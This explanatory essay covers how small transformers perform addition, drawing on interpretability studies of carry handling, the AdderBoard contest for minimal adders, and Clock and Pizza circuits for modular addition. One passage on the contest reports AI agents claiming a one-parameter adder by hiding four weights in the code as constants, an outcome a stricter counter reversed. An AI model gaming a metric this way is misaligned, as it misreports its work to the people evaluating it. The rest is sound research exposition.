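The way carries work partly explains this agreement. There are four possible rules for turning an incoming carry of 0 or 1 into an outgoing carry of 0 or 1: always output 0, always output 1, pass the carry on, or reverse it. No column of digits can reverse a carry, because a larger total never turns a carry into no carry, so three rules remain. Any procedure that summarises a column before the incoming carry is available therefore has to distinguish at least these three cases, whether an engineer designs it or training produces it. TriAdd combines columns by applying one column's rule after another's. The three researchers describe their left-to-right algorithm as novel, which may be true of the complete procedure but not of how it combines carries.

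Rules applied in sequence also give the same result however they are grouped. Draper, Kutin and colleagues (2008), in *A Logarithmic-Depth Quantum Carry-Lookahead Adder*, explain how a hardware adder uses this. It combines the rules for neighbouring columns in pairs, then combines those pairs, so each round doubles the number of columns covered. Sixteen columns take four rounds, whereas combining them one at a time would take fifteen steps.

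The transformers did not adopt that arrangement, at least in the one five-digit addition model whose steps the three researchers spell out. In their pseudocode, the model computes the states of the hundreds and tens columns while the second number is still coming in, and builds the combined states from the units upwards. The model therefore resembles a carry-lookahead adder in its three states and the rule for combining them, but not in the layout that makes the hardware fast.

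### Looking for the subtasks, and keeping only what was found

To look for the procedure in all the accurate models, the researchers divided each network into nodes, each a single attention head or MLP at one token position. For each subtask and column, they searched automatically for nodes that attend to the right digits from a suitable position.

A carry state must be available before the network writes any digit that depends on it. In one five-digit model, ablating a head at the position of the last question digit damaged the top four answer digits but left the tens and units intact. Ablating a node that supplies the carry into the hundreds should have this effect, because only the hundreds digit and those above it can depend on that carry.

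To test whether the 48 nodes on their map of a five-digit addition model were enough, the researchers ablated all the others. The model has 152 nodes: three heads and an MLP in each of two layers, at each of 19 positions. With only the mapped nodes intact, it kept 0.94 of its accuracy. With random sets of nodes intact instead, it kept 0.00, so its accuracy depends on which nodes remain.

With resampled values in the discarded nodes, the figure dropped seriously, from 0.94 to 0.62. A node that plays no part in addition should not lower the figure, whatever value it holds. Some of the discarded nodes probably pass on duplicates of information that the map already covers. Silencing a duplicate of a carry has little effect, but resampling replaces it with the carry from another sum, which may contradict the right one. *Through the Looking Glass* reports a far steeper fall between the two methods,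 so 0.62 is respectable by comparison, but 0.94 alone would overstate how complete the map is.

### Swapping carries in trained models

The researchers used activation patching and path patching on four models: a six-digit and an eight-digit model for addition alone, and one of each size for both addition and subtraction. They copied values between questions with different carries and checked whether the answer changed as it would under the algorithm. As a control, they used matched swaps to distinguish the effect of the carry from that of a general disturbance. In these models, several heads bring the resolved carry to the position that outputs the answer digit, where an MLP in the last layer combines it with the column sum. Earlier analyses, including the one-layer study, had left open how a network resolves a carry that crosses several columns.

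They also moved the carry signal gradually from its "no carry" value to its "carry" value, and the answer digit switched at a threshold instead of changing gradually. The column formulas behave the same way, and a threshold would keep small fluctuations from causing errors in a network. They saw this switch in addition models of five sizes and in the mixed models.

The clearest numbers come from subtraction, where a column borrows from its neighbour instead of carrying into it. In the six-digit mixed model, swapping a group of three heads together changed the answer digit every time, while a control swap matched on the column that decides the borrow never did. Swapping any one of the three heads alone had almost no effect.

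### Spare heads

That last result exposes a weakness in how the researchers built their maps. They identified important nodes partly by ablating them one at a time, and a head with two working substitutes looks unimportant under that test. When they kept only the mapped nodes of the mixed model, it still produced the right sign for every answer but got particular digits of the subtractions wrong. The missing parts were last-layer heads at the positions of those digits. Each was dispensable on its own, so the researchers had left them off the map or recorded them only for some other job.

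Putting back about ten of these nodes restored subtraction to at least 0.94. Adding ten random nodes did almost nothing, and it took about 80 to make much difference. The repair is convincing, but it took a second kind of experiment to find what the first had missed.

This problem is more awkward in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which contribute little until an experimenter ablates the head that normally does a job, then take over part of that job. They cite *The Hydra Effect* for an estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of the lost contribution. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well ablation finds the backups in GPT-2 small, on a task of choosing the right name to end a sentence. Its score is the chance of ranking a true backup head above another head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75,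 depending on the replacement value. Ranking heads by their effect after others were ablated scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

If removing a head from an adder does no harm, the head may be idle, or another head may be doing the same job. In tests on the addition models, no single node was necessary, but removing all the nodes of one class caused failures. The gap between these two effects grew with the number of digits. A design usually gives each job to one head, so a trained network that follows the same procedure with three heads per job would fail a test that removes only one.

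### What stays the same from model to model

Across the accurate models, the researchers found the same subtasks, each performed after the ones it depends on. Each model computes the column sums, the three-valued carry states and the resolved carries, and combines them when it produces the answer.

Much else varies between models. A subtask can sit in different heads in different models, or two heads at the same position can share it. Some models also compute an ordinary carry flag, which is redundant once the three states are available. The number of spare heads and the timing also differ. The resolved carry appears two tokens late in models for five and six digits and three tokens late for eight digits. Borrow delivery took three heads in the six-digit mixed model and one in the eight-digit model, so redundancy does not grow with size in every part of the network.

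In terms of the five levels of match, the subtasks match but the places where the network carries them out differ. A head-by-head comparison of attention maps would score two of these models as quite different.

In the mixed models, the same parts can also do several jobs. When the researchers started a mixed model from the weights of a trained adder, most of the inherited nodes came to be used for subtraction as well. A head that had computed column sums typically learned to compute column differences too, for both positive and negative answers. Ablating such a head on addition problems alone would have correctly identified its role in addition but missed its role in subtraction.

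### An algorithm found in the models it explains

Cho and colleagues wrote down their two-head adder before looking for it in a trained network. Here, the researchers studied the models first, wrote an algorithm that fitted what they saw, and then tested the models against it. Those tests support the claim that the algorithm describes these networks, but they are not evidence that training finds what a person would have designed beforehand, because the researchers were free to revise the algorithm until it fitted.

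The researchers' pseudocode for the five-digit model was their third hypothesis, reached by alternating between experiments and mathematical operations. A Python version added a million pairs of numbers without an error, but that test only checks that the algorithm adds correctly. At two nodes, they could not tell whether the network used two states or three, and they note that the pseudocode would work either way with small changes. The experiments therefore did not identify a single algorithm, even for this model.

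Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which generates a hypothesis, from confirmatory patching, which checks the complete circuit on a wide range of inputs. The test that kept 48 nodes and the swaps with matched controls are both confirmatory in their sense. The same subtasks also turned up in the other accurate models, which had different random starts and sizes, and this provides some independent support. For most of these models, the evidence comes from the automated search and ablation, without the detailed patching. The sufficiency and repair results come from one training run for each model and class of question.

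The researchers also acknowledge that they have not shown any single head selecting the deciding digit. In 555 + 448, such a head would have to find the 5 and the 8 in the units column, past two columns that sum to 9. The researchers show that the resolved carry arrives and that the network uses it, but not how the network identifies the column that produced it. With ten or more digits, the signal separating a carry from no carry also weakens, which makes its source harder to trace.

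They suggest that this weakening fits a place-value code, which would be an alternative to working through three states. A head could add up the column sums, weighting each column a tenth as much as the one to its left. For 555 + 448 the total is 9 + 0.9 + 0.13 = 10.03, which is at least 10, so there is a carry. For 555 + 443 it is 9.98, so there is none. This gives the right carry without representing the three states separately. But each extra column makes the smallest difference that matters ten times smaller, so a carry would become hard to tell from no carry in long numbers.

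The pseudocode supports the same conclusion, since it places the combined state of four columns in a single first-layer head. A first-layer head can read the digits but not the column states computed at other positions, so it cannot be applying TriAdd to those states one after another. A weighted sum of the digits would give it the carry in one step. Carry swaps would not easily distinguish the two methods, because both deliver the same carry to the same MLP.

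## Reading the weights of very small adders, hand-set and trained

Patching could not show whether the accurate adders in the 46-model study use carry states or a weighted sum of the digits. In a network with a few dozen weights, a person can in principle read the procedure off the weights. Networks this small exist mainly because of AdderBoard, a contest Papailiopoulos maintains. It began in early 2026, when Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Codex produced one with 1,644 parameters and Claude Code one with 6,080. Other people joined, and by October 2026 the smallest adder with hand-set weights had five parameters.

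### Rules and records

An entry receives two whole numbers of up to ten digits and writes their sum one digit at a time, with each digit fed back as input. It must contain self-attention. The code that runs it must be able to do another task when given different weights, which rules out Python code that pairs up the digits or passes on carries. Entrants may choose the input format, including reversed digits. Papailiopoulos keeps separate tables for hand-set weights and for weights found by a general-purpose learning algorithm.

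Each entry is tested on 10,000 random sums and ten edge cases, including the longest carry chains. An adder that mishandles long carry chains can still pass the 99% threshold. Suppose a network computes each answer digit from its own column and the three columns to its right. It fails only when those three columns each sum to 9 and a carry comes in from further right, which happens in about 0.3% of random ten-digit sums. If it used only two columns to the right, it would fail in about 3.6% of sums and miss the threshold. The leading entries in both tables scored 100%, so they must handle long chains.

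The contest counts unique parameter values, so a number used in several places counts once, and fixed position encodings don't count. In April 2026 the smallest hand-set adder in the tables had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained adder with 57, which seems to be the fewest so far for a trained one. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a hand-set adder with 5.

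These figures depend heavily on the counting rule. Alex Litzenberger's hand-set adder is listed at 36 parameters, but *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* (2026) gives 95 non-zero weights for the design. The lower figure leaves out weights that only copy a value. Another version of the code, *TinyAdder*, is counted at 9 parameters, though Litzenberger concedes in comments that it pushes the rules. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a parallel contest in which frozen values count too. When Ganesan set AI agents to shrink the five-parameter adder further, they reported a single parameter within minutes, because they had moved the other four weights into the code as constants. A stricter counter returned 5 again.

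A "hand-set" adder may now have been designed by an AI. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced the five-parameter adder from the contest rules in eight minutes. In *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder*, Arch222 credits Codex with an entire 22-parameter entry. A person can still follow these adders' procedures step by step, so the designs can still be compared with trained networks.

### Five parameters, step by step

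Ganesan's adder has one layer with two attention heads. Its input is the ten digits of the first number, starting with the units, then a 0, the ten digits of the second number, another 0, and the digits of the answer as the model generates them. Digits in the same column are therefore 11 places apart. The position encoding is a fixed wave that repeats every 11 places, so all the digits in a column get the same position vector, as in position coupling.

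The first of the five parameters is an angle, ω = 2π/10, or 36 degrees. A digit d enters the network as the single number ωd. The other four parameters set the sharpness of the attention (60), the steepness of a gate (30), the gate's threshold (1.5ω) and the gain on the first head (2).

Suppose the network is adding 653 and 49. It has output the ones digit, 2, and the tens digit, 0, and must next output the hundreds digit. It computes that digit as follows, with values in units of ω.

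1. The first head looks one column ahead of the digit just written and averages the 6 and the 0, which gives 3.
2. The second head looks at the column just finished and combines the 5, the 4 and the written 0 into (5 + 4 − 0)/3 = 3.
3. The gate compares this second number with 1.5. It is larger, so the gate outputs a carry of 1.
4. The gain doubles the first head's 3 to recover the sum 6, and the carry makes it 7.
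5. Each candidate digit k gets the score cos(ω(7 − k)). That is 1 for the digit 7, 0.81 for 6 and 8, and less for the rest, so the network writes 7.

The second step works because a_i + b_i − s_i is 9 or 10 when a column produces a carry and 0 or −1 when it does not. Dividing by 3 gives at least 3 with a carry and at most 0 without one, so the threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases by a wide margin.

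The angle is 36 degrees so that a total of 10 makes a full turn. The total for the tens digit is 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so the digit 0 gets the top score, and the network never has to check whether a total has reached 10. Networks trained on modular addition also place numbers on circles.

Cho and colleagues' hand-built adder and its trained counterpart divide the work between two heads in the same way. But the hand-built one represents digits as plain numbers on a line, so its MLP has to subtract 10 when a total is too large for one digit.

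### An adder that never computes a carry

Litzenberger's adder uses the other method, a weighted sum. It outputs the answer's digits in the usual order and never pairs the digits in a column.

The first of its two layers computes each digit's place value. It uses ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers a head's attention score steadily with distance. Litzenberger sets the slope so that each step back cuts the weight to a tenth. A head that looks back at the start marker therefore gives it a tenth as much weight at each successive digit, and these weights are the place values up to a constant factor. The plus and equals signs restart the count. The method requires a variant of softmax whose weights need not sum to 1, because ordinary softmax would rescale the weights so that they no longer differed by powers of ten.

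In the second layer, one head averages the digits, each multiplied by its place value. Operand digits count as positive, and answer digits that the model has already written count as negative. Once corrected for sequence length, this average equals the part of the sum still to be written.

For 653 + 49, the network starts with 702. In the hundreds place, candidate digit k stands for (k + 0.5) × 100, and the network picks the candidate nearest to 702. The digit 7 stands for 750, which is 48 away, and 6 stands for 650, which is 52 away, so it writes 7. Subtracting 700 leaves 2. In the tens place, 0 stands for 5 and 1 stands for 15, so it writes 0. In the units place, 2 is midway between 1.5 and 2.5, the values for digits 1 and 2, so the design has to round up to write 2.

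This adder adds perfectly but contains no carry, so a researcher who searched it for "use carry" or for three-valued carry states would find neither. Without carries, one number has to hold the entire sum. That takes at least 11 decimal digits, and 32-bit floating-point numbers hold about 7, so the adder runs in double precision. A milder form of this problem appeared in the 46-model study, where the carry signal weakened in longer numbers.

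Litzenberger doubts that training could find these weights, partly because the output scores are large enough to make training unstable, and partly because almost nobody trains in double precision. If Litzenberger is right, it would be unsurprising for a trained adder to differ from this design.

### MicroAdder

Zarechnev's trained adder has one layer, one attention head and an MLP with two hidden units. Its residual stream holds only five numbers per position, two for the digit and three for the place. It reads and writes numbers starting with the ones digit, and it got all 10,010 test sums right.

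The ten digits lie on an arc of a circle. Three trained numbers fix the whole arrangement: the radius (11.07), the starting angle and the step from one digit to the next, about 7.7 degrees. The arc makes addition easy. If a head puts half its weight on each of two digits x and y, trigonometry gives

average = radius × cos((x − y) × step/2), at the angle start + step × (x + y)/2

so the direction of the average depends only on x + y. The average of 6 and 0 points the same way as that of 5 and 1, and as the digit 3 itself. It is 8% shorter than the vector for 3, so the length carries a little information about which digits went in. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive page on an earlier version, describes the same effect in terms of height: the higher the averaged point, the larger the sum.

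The head's attention pattern depends only on position. Digits in the same column share a position vector on a fixed spiral, with neighbouring columns 36 degrees apart. Queries and keys come from the same matrix, and one trained angle, 28 degrees in the final model, rotates the queries relative to the keys. Without that rotation, the attention score from column 3 to column 4 would equal the score from column 4 to column 3, which makes it hard for a head to attend one column ahead from every column.

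The arc covers only 69 degrees, unlike Ganesan's full circle, so a total of 10 does not come round to 0 by itself and the network has to move the result back. The two hidden units detect a total that has reached 10, with one pushing the result up and the other pulling it down. The step detector r(x − 9) − r(x − 10) needs two units for the same reason, and hand-set entries with 20 and 33 parameters contain a similar pair. With a single hidden unit, Zarechnev got only 60% of the tokens right. Finally, the network takes the dot product of its vector with each of the ten digit vectors and writes the digit with the largest result.

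Training needed a lot of help. Because long carry chains are rare, Zarechnev made 80% of the early training examples carry-heavy sums. According to the *MicroAdder* README, which Zarechnev published under the username evindor, this share fell steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. Training also started with short numbers and progressed to longer ones. Around step 44,000, when the extra carry-heavy examples were nearly gone, the model began to get complete sums right.

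An earlier schedule cut the carry-heavy examples whenever accuracy rose. Accuracy then dropped, the schedule restored them, and the cycle kept repeating. About one random start in ten succeeded in a 75-parameter model trained with that schedule and a smaller share of carries. All three runs of a 74-parameter model succeeded with the fixed schedule. The improvement looks real, but Zarechnev's claim of a 100% success rate is based on those three runs.

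### How MicroAdder gets its carries

Zarechnev gives two accounts of how the model handles carries. According to the introduction, a one-layer model cannot chain carries through earlier answer digits, because those digits do not exist yet, so it must look ahead at the inputs as a carry-lookahead adder does. According to a later passage, once the model had to reuse its weights, training found "autoregressive carry propagation", in which carries travel through the written answer. The two accounts may describe different versions of the model.

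The argument for look-ahead fails in MicroAdder's format. The network writes the units digit first, so it has already written every lower answer digit when it needs a carry.

The test results also count against it. The carry at the end of a ten-column chain can depend on the units digits, so a single head working from the inputs alone would have to add up all ten columns, with weights that fall tenfold at each step. Litzenberger needs double precision for this calculation. If the network can also use the digit it has already written, it needs only one finished column to work out the carry. It therefore very probably uses its output to pass carries from column to column.

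The write-up doesn't settle whether the network recovers the carry from the digit it has already written or computes it directly from the inputs, but an easy test would. The test is to give the network 653 + 49 with the wrong tens digit already written, 9 instead of 0. If the network uses the written digit, it will get 5 + 4 − 9 = 0, which indicates no carry, and write 6 in the hundreds place. If it uses only the inputs, it will still write 7.

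Whichever account is right, the head cannot put exactly half its weight on each digit of the new column. The answer digit just written is already in the residual stream, but the operand digits of lower columns can reach the MLP only through MicroAdder's single head, so some of that head's attention must go to them. The head must therefore do something like reading two columns with unequal weights. Cho and colleagues' two-head model could have learned to do this with one head but did not.

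### Part by part

| Part | Ganesan's adder (hand-set) | Litzenberger's adder (hand-set) | MicroAdder (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit written | Units | Highest | Units |
| Form of a digit | Angle, 36° per digit | Plain value | Point on an arc, 7.7° per digit |
| Digit alignment | Fixed wave shared by each column | Place values | Fixed spiral shared by each column |
| Reading the columns | One head for each of two columns | Running sum of everything | One head for all columns |
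| Carry | Steep gate | None | Two smooth hidden units |
| Choice of output digit | Largest cosine | Nearest value | Largest dot product |

MicroAdder is more similar to Ganesan's adder than Ganesan's is to Litzenberger's. MicroAdder and Ganesan's adder both average pairs of digits, represent them as angles, find columns by position and choose the output by comparing angles. If MicroAdder's carries do pass through the output, the two also divide addition into the same subtasks. They differ in how many heads read the digits and in how they turn a total of 10 into 0.

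However, training produced only part of this similarity. Zarechnev wrote the formula for the arc, gave each column a shared position vector, and restricted the head to using position. The rotation between queries and keys came from a hand-set adder with 40 parameters. Other trained entries near the top of the table, including the one with 62 parameters, use the same three-number arc, so their agreement is not independent evidence that training favours arcs.

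The history of the model is more informative, because Zarechnev often trained a larger version, inspected its weights, and then built in the structure they had converged to. One earlier version could have placed its digits on an ellipse, but after training the two radii were within 0.5% of each other, which is nearly a circle. This is weaker evidence if the radii also started out equal. In another version, the queries and keys had five dimensions, and training left one of them almost unused. In the 67-parameter version, the MLP wrote almost entirely into the directions that the output matrix reads.

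Other constraints had no such precedent. Before Zarechnev merged the head's value matrix with the output matrix, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.30, so they pointed in somewhat opposed directions. The model still learned to add with a single matrix in both roles. The 57- and 67-parameter versions also scale the five numbers of the residual stream very differently. One magnifies a position coordinate and the other a digit coordinate, so at this size too, perfect adders with nearly the same architecture can have quite different weights.

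### What the gap in parameters measures

Zarechnev calls the difference between hand-set and trained parameter counts the "discoverability gap" and put it at a factor of 1.43, with 57 parameters for the trained adder and 40 for the hand-set one. The gap grew to a factor of more than 11 when Ganesan designed a smaller hand-set adder, though the trained model hadn't changed. Trained counts fell just as quickly. Papailiopoulos noted that several entrants had seen accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, but later entrants went far below that by sharing and factorising weights. The gap therefore depends a good deal on how hard people have worked on each kind of adder.

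Part of the difference comes from aids to training. Zarechnev attributes the extra parameters to five learned normalisation weights, three numbers for the position of the highest answer digit, and soft carry thresholds, which take more capacity than sharp ones. None of these implies a different procedure. Ganesan's steep gate would also be hard for an optimizer to find, because away from the threshold the gate's output barely changes when the weights do, leaving almost no signal about which way to move them.

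The direct way to separate how easily a design trains from whether training finds a different circuit is to randomise the weights of a hand-set architecture and train it. Nobody seems to have published this experiment on the contest's hand-set designs. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* comes closest, though it replaces attention with a convolution, which applies the same few weights to each group of neighbouring columns. The post sketches a construction with about ten parameters, which uses convolution weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on a column and the two below it, and five ReLU units to extract the digit and the carry. The predicted accuracy is 99.5%, which must be the figure for single digits, since a window with two lower columns misses a carry in about 3.6% of complete ten-digit sums.

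The post reports that even this simple design is hard to reach by training, which has difficulty finding weights that differ by factors of ten. The models in the post's title have 181 parameters. Only about one digit in twenty depends on the 0.01 weight, because that weight matters only when the column above it sums to 9.

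## Reading the weights of modular addition networks

Zarechnev wrote the formula that places MicroAdder's digits on an arc. Networks trained on a simpler task, addition modulo a fixed number, learn to arrange numbers on circles without being given a formula, and researchers have worked out from the weights most of the procedure these networks use.

Adding modulo p means adding two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. Each number is a single token, so there are no columns to align or digits to carry.

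A person building a network for modular addition would probably think of two designs. One is a lookup table with an entry for every pair of numbers, or 12,769 entries for p = 113. The other adds the numbers normally and subtracts p if the total is at least p. That test takes two hidden units, the same number as detecting a carry.

Neither design naturally suits a network that learns from examples. A table has no entry for a pair that was missing from training. The subtraction rule needs the numbers in counting order, but the network receives arbitrary tokens, with no sign that 5 comes after 4. The examples don't reveal this order either. Multiplying every number by 3 modulo 7 turns 5 + 4 = 2 into 1 + 5 = 6, which is also correct. Every other sum in the addition table stays correct too, so the order 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 fits the data exactly as well as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

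### Adding angles

Adding numbers as angles on a circle gives the remainder automatically, because a total of p returns to 0, as a total of 10 does in Ganesan's adder. Each number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle.

A network can store an angle as its cosine and sine. Adding two angles then takes products:

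cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Each candidate answer c gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

When p is prime, this reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct c.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, so that w is about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first formula gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.87 + 0.09, or about 0.97. Those are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is the angle of 2. The scores are:

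| Candidate c | k = 1 alone | k = 1 and 2 added | k = 1, 2 and 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

With a single frequency, 1 and 3 score only slightly lower than the right answer. Frequency 2 puts different numbers next to each other, so adding its scores widens the right answer's lead. With all three frequencies (4, 5 and 6 only repeat them), every wrong answer gets the same score, as it would in a lookup table. A few frequencies are therefore enough to approximate the table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the addition table as shared waves instead of independent entries, and adds that a network need not implement the formula literally.

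### A transformer trained modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 hidden units on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. It soon got every training pair right, but the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. In the finished network, they found the angle procedure, with the scores from several frequencies added together.

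The first evidence came from Fourier analysis, which splits any list of numbers into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the network's table of number vectors, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A 113-by-512 matrix turns hidden units into scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size.

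They then checked what the hidden units supply along those ten directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, they found

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

which is very nearly a multiple of cos(w(a + b)). A single term of this kind explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in each direction. At the level of single neurons, 433 of the 512 were close to simple combinations of waves and products of waves at one frequency. Replacing all 433 with those formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

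The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The other frequencies were therefore slightly harmful, and are probably left over from the early phase when the network memorised examples.

The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency separates the candidate answers too weakly. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one short of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99.

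Four more networks with different random starts used the same procedure at three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies mostly differed between networks. This variation is expected because no frequency is inherently better than the rest. Multiplying all the numbers by a constant turns one frequency into another without changing the task.

The attention heads in this network adjust how much they attend to a based on the values of a and b, which the heads of a column adder don't need to do. The weight on a is roughly one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Each head multiplies what it reads by these weights, which gives products of waves. Two of the heads make such products, at frequencies 35 and 52. In the other two, the weights on a add up to about 1, so together these heads pass on the sum of the two number vectors. The products at 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come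 mainly from the hidden units, so even this one network multiplies in two places, the attention heads and the hidden units.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that where a network multiplies can change the algorithm it learns. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. Model B used ordinary attention, while Model A gave every position the same fixed weight regardless of the input numbers. Both learned to represent numbers as points on circles.

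Model B used the procedure above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Model A used another, which they call the Pizza because it works inside the circle. It starts by averaging the two vectors, as MicroAdder does. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so it lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the answer. The network then has to double that angle. It can do so without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and hidden units can easily compute absolute values. The resulting scores differ from the Clock's by one factor:

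Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

MicroAdder's midpoints stay near the rim because its digits cover only a short arc, but on a full circle the midpoint can fall almost at the centre. Modulo 7 with k = 1, the Pizza scores the correct answer to 5 + 4 at 0.90 but the correct answer to 5 + 2 at only 0.22, because 5 and 2 are nearly opposite each other. The Clock scores both at 1. A Pizza network therefore depends more on having several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles in each model, Model A got 91.4% of sums right and Model B got all of them right.

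Two metrics sorted the networks automatically. Q_abc is the score of candidate c on the inputs a and b, and E_a and E_b are the input vectors.

- Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the gradient of Q_abc with respect to E_a and its gradient with respect to E_b. It is near 1 for a Pizza, which adds the vectors first, and lower for a Clock, which multiplies them.
- Distance irrelevance looks only at the scores of correct answers. It is their average standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b, divided by their standard deviation over all pairs. A Pizza has a low value, because a − b largely determines its scores.

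Model A had a symmetricity of 99% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while Model B had 33% and 0.85.

Model A's symmetry is weak evidence about what the model learned, because fixed attention adds the two vectors before any nonlinear step, which nearly guarantees symmetry. The dependence on a − b is better evidence, because hidden units could in principle have corrected for the length of the midpoint. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula also explained more of the variation in Model A's scores, about 99% compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

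Zhong and colleagues trained many networks between the two extremes by mixing a share of ordinary attention into the fixed attention. At a width of 128, networks changed fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock as that share rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to change. All these networks gave perfect answers, but changing this one number in the architecture was enough to change which algorithm they learned. Some networks in between may run a Clock at some frequencies and a Pizza at others, as the division of labour in Nanda and colleagues' transformer also suggests.

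Most of the successful networks did not cleanly fit either the Clock or the Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy counted as circular, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The strict test for circularity required each of the four main directions to be almost a pure wave, so a network that used waves but blended several frequencies in one direction would fail. In some of the networks that failed, the number vectors traced a three-dimensional curve or a line, and the add-then-subtract rule would also need a line. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study, and their figures are a good reason not to treat the Clock and the Pizza as the only possibilities.

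### Explicit solutions, and which came first

Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit weights for the task. The network has no attention and squares its hidden units. On inputs a and b, a hidden unit at frequency k computes

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))²

with random angles φ and ψ, and it adds to the score of c with weight cos(wc + φ + ψ). Expanding the square gives several terms, one of which is cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ). Multiplied by the output weight, that term leaves ½cos(w(a + b − c)), in which the random angles have cancelled. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) writes out the derivation and shows that every other term keeps a random angle. With enough hidden units, those terms average out to nothing.

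Gromov reported that the same weights also work with other nonlinear functions, but had no proof. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) has since proved this for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When p is an odd prime, the probability that the network gives the right sum tends to 1 as its width grows.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) trained a network without attention to add four numbers modulo 11 and measured how far each neuron's weights concentrate on one frequency, on a scale where the explicit solution scores 1. Training made the neurons' weights more periodic, and the paper describes the result as qualitatively similar to the explicit solution.

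However, the design did not come before the trained circuit. Zhong and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues with reporting circular number vectors in trained networks in 2022. Gromov's weights and the analysis by Nanda and colleagues both appeared in January 2023, and the Pizza had no explicit formula until Zhong and colleagues had studied networks that use it. As with the algorithm fitted to the 46 column adders, the likeness shows that people can recognise what training finds and write it down exactly, but it is poor evidence that training finds what people would design. A mathematician might have proposed the circle in advance, since waves are the standard tool for anything that repeats. But the lookup table and the subtraction rule are more obvious designs, and neither describes these networks.

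A proof from general principles is stronger support than a formula written to match. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, supplied one. The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the best wrong one, for weights of a fixed overall size, and there is theoretical reason to think that gradient training favours large margins. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the theorem for networks with squared hidden units and a width of at least 4(p − 1). Any such network with the largest possible margin must have these properties:

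1. Each neuron uses cosines of a single frequency for both inputs and for the output.
2. The two input phases add up to the output phase, as φ and ψ do in Gromov's weights.
3. Every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that solves the task without this sparse use of frequencies. A network can therefore add modulo p without waves, and trained networks use them because training favors a large margin.

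The third property fails for the transformer Nanda and colleagues studied, which used five frequencies out of 56. This does not contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover transformers or networks that limit the size of their weights in the usual way. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable number vectors learn all the frequencies. Adding either such vectors or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and the researchers say they don't know why.

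He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, checked the first two properties in a network with 512 ReLU units, trained on the whole table modulo 23. Every neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all eleven. The network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so φ and ψ are equal, and the output phase was twice the input phase, as the second property requires. In the version with squared units, sharing the weights also produces false peaks in the score at 2a and 2b, half as high as the true peak, because the phases cancel there too. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 3 and 1. He and colleagues call the result a "flawed indicator", but the network still picks the right answer because the true peak is the highest.

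They also proved how a neuron acquires its frequency. The frequencies in its random starting weights grow at different rates, and the one with the largest initial strength and the best-matched phases comes to dominate. The details therefore depend on chance, but the general form is predictable.

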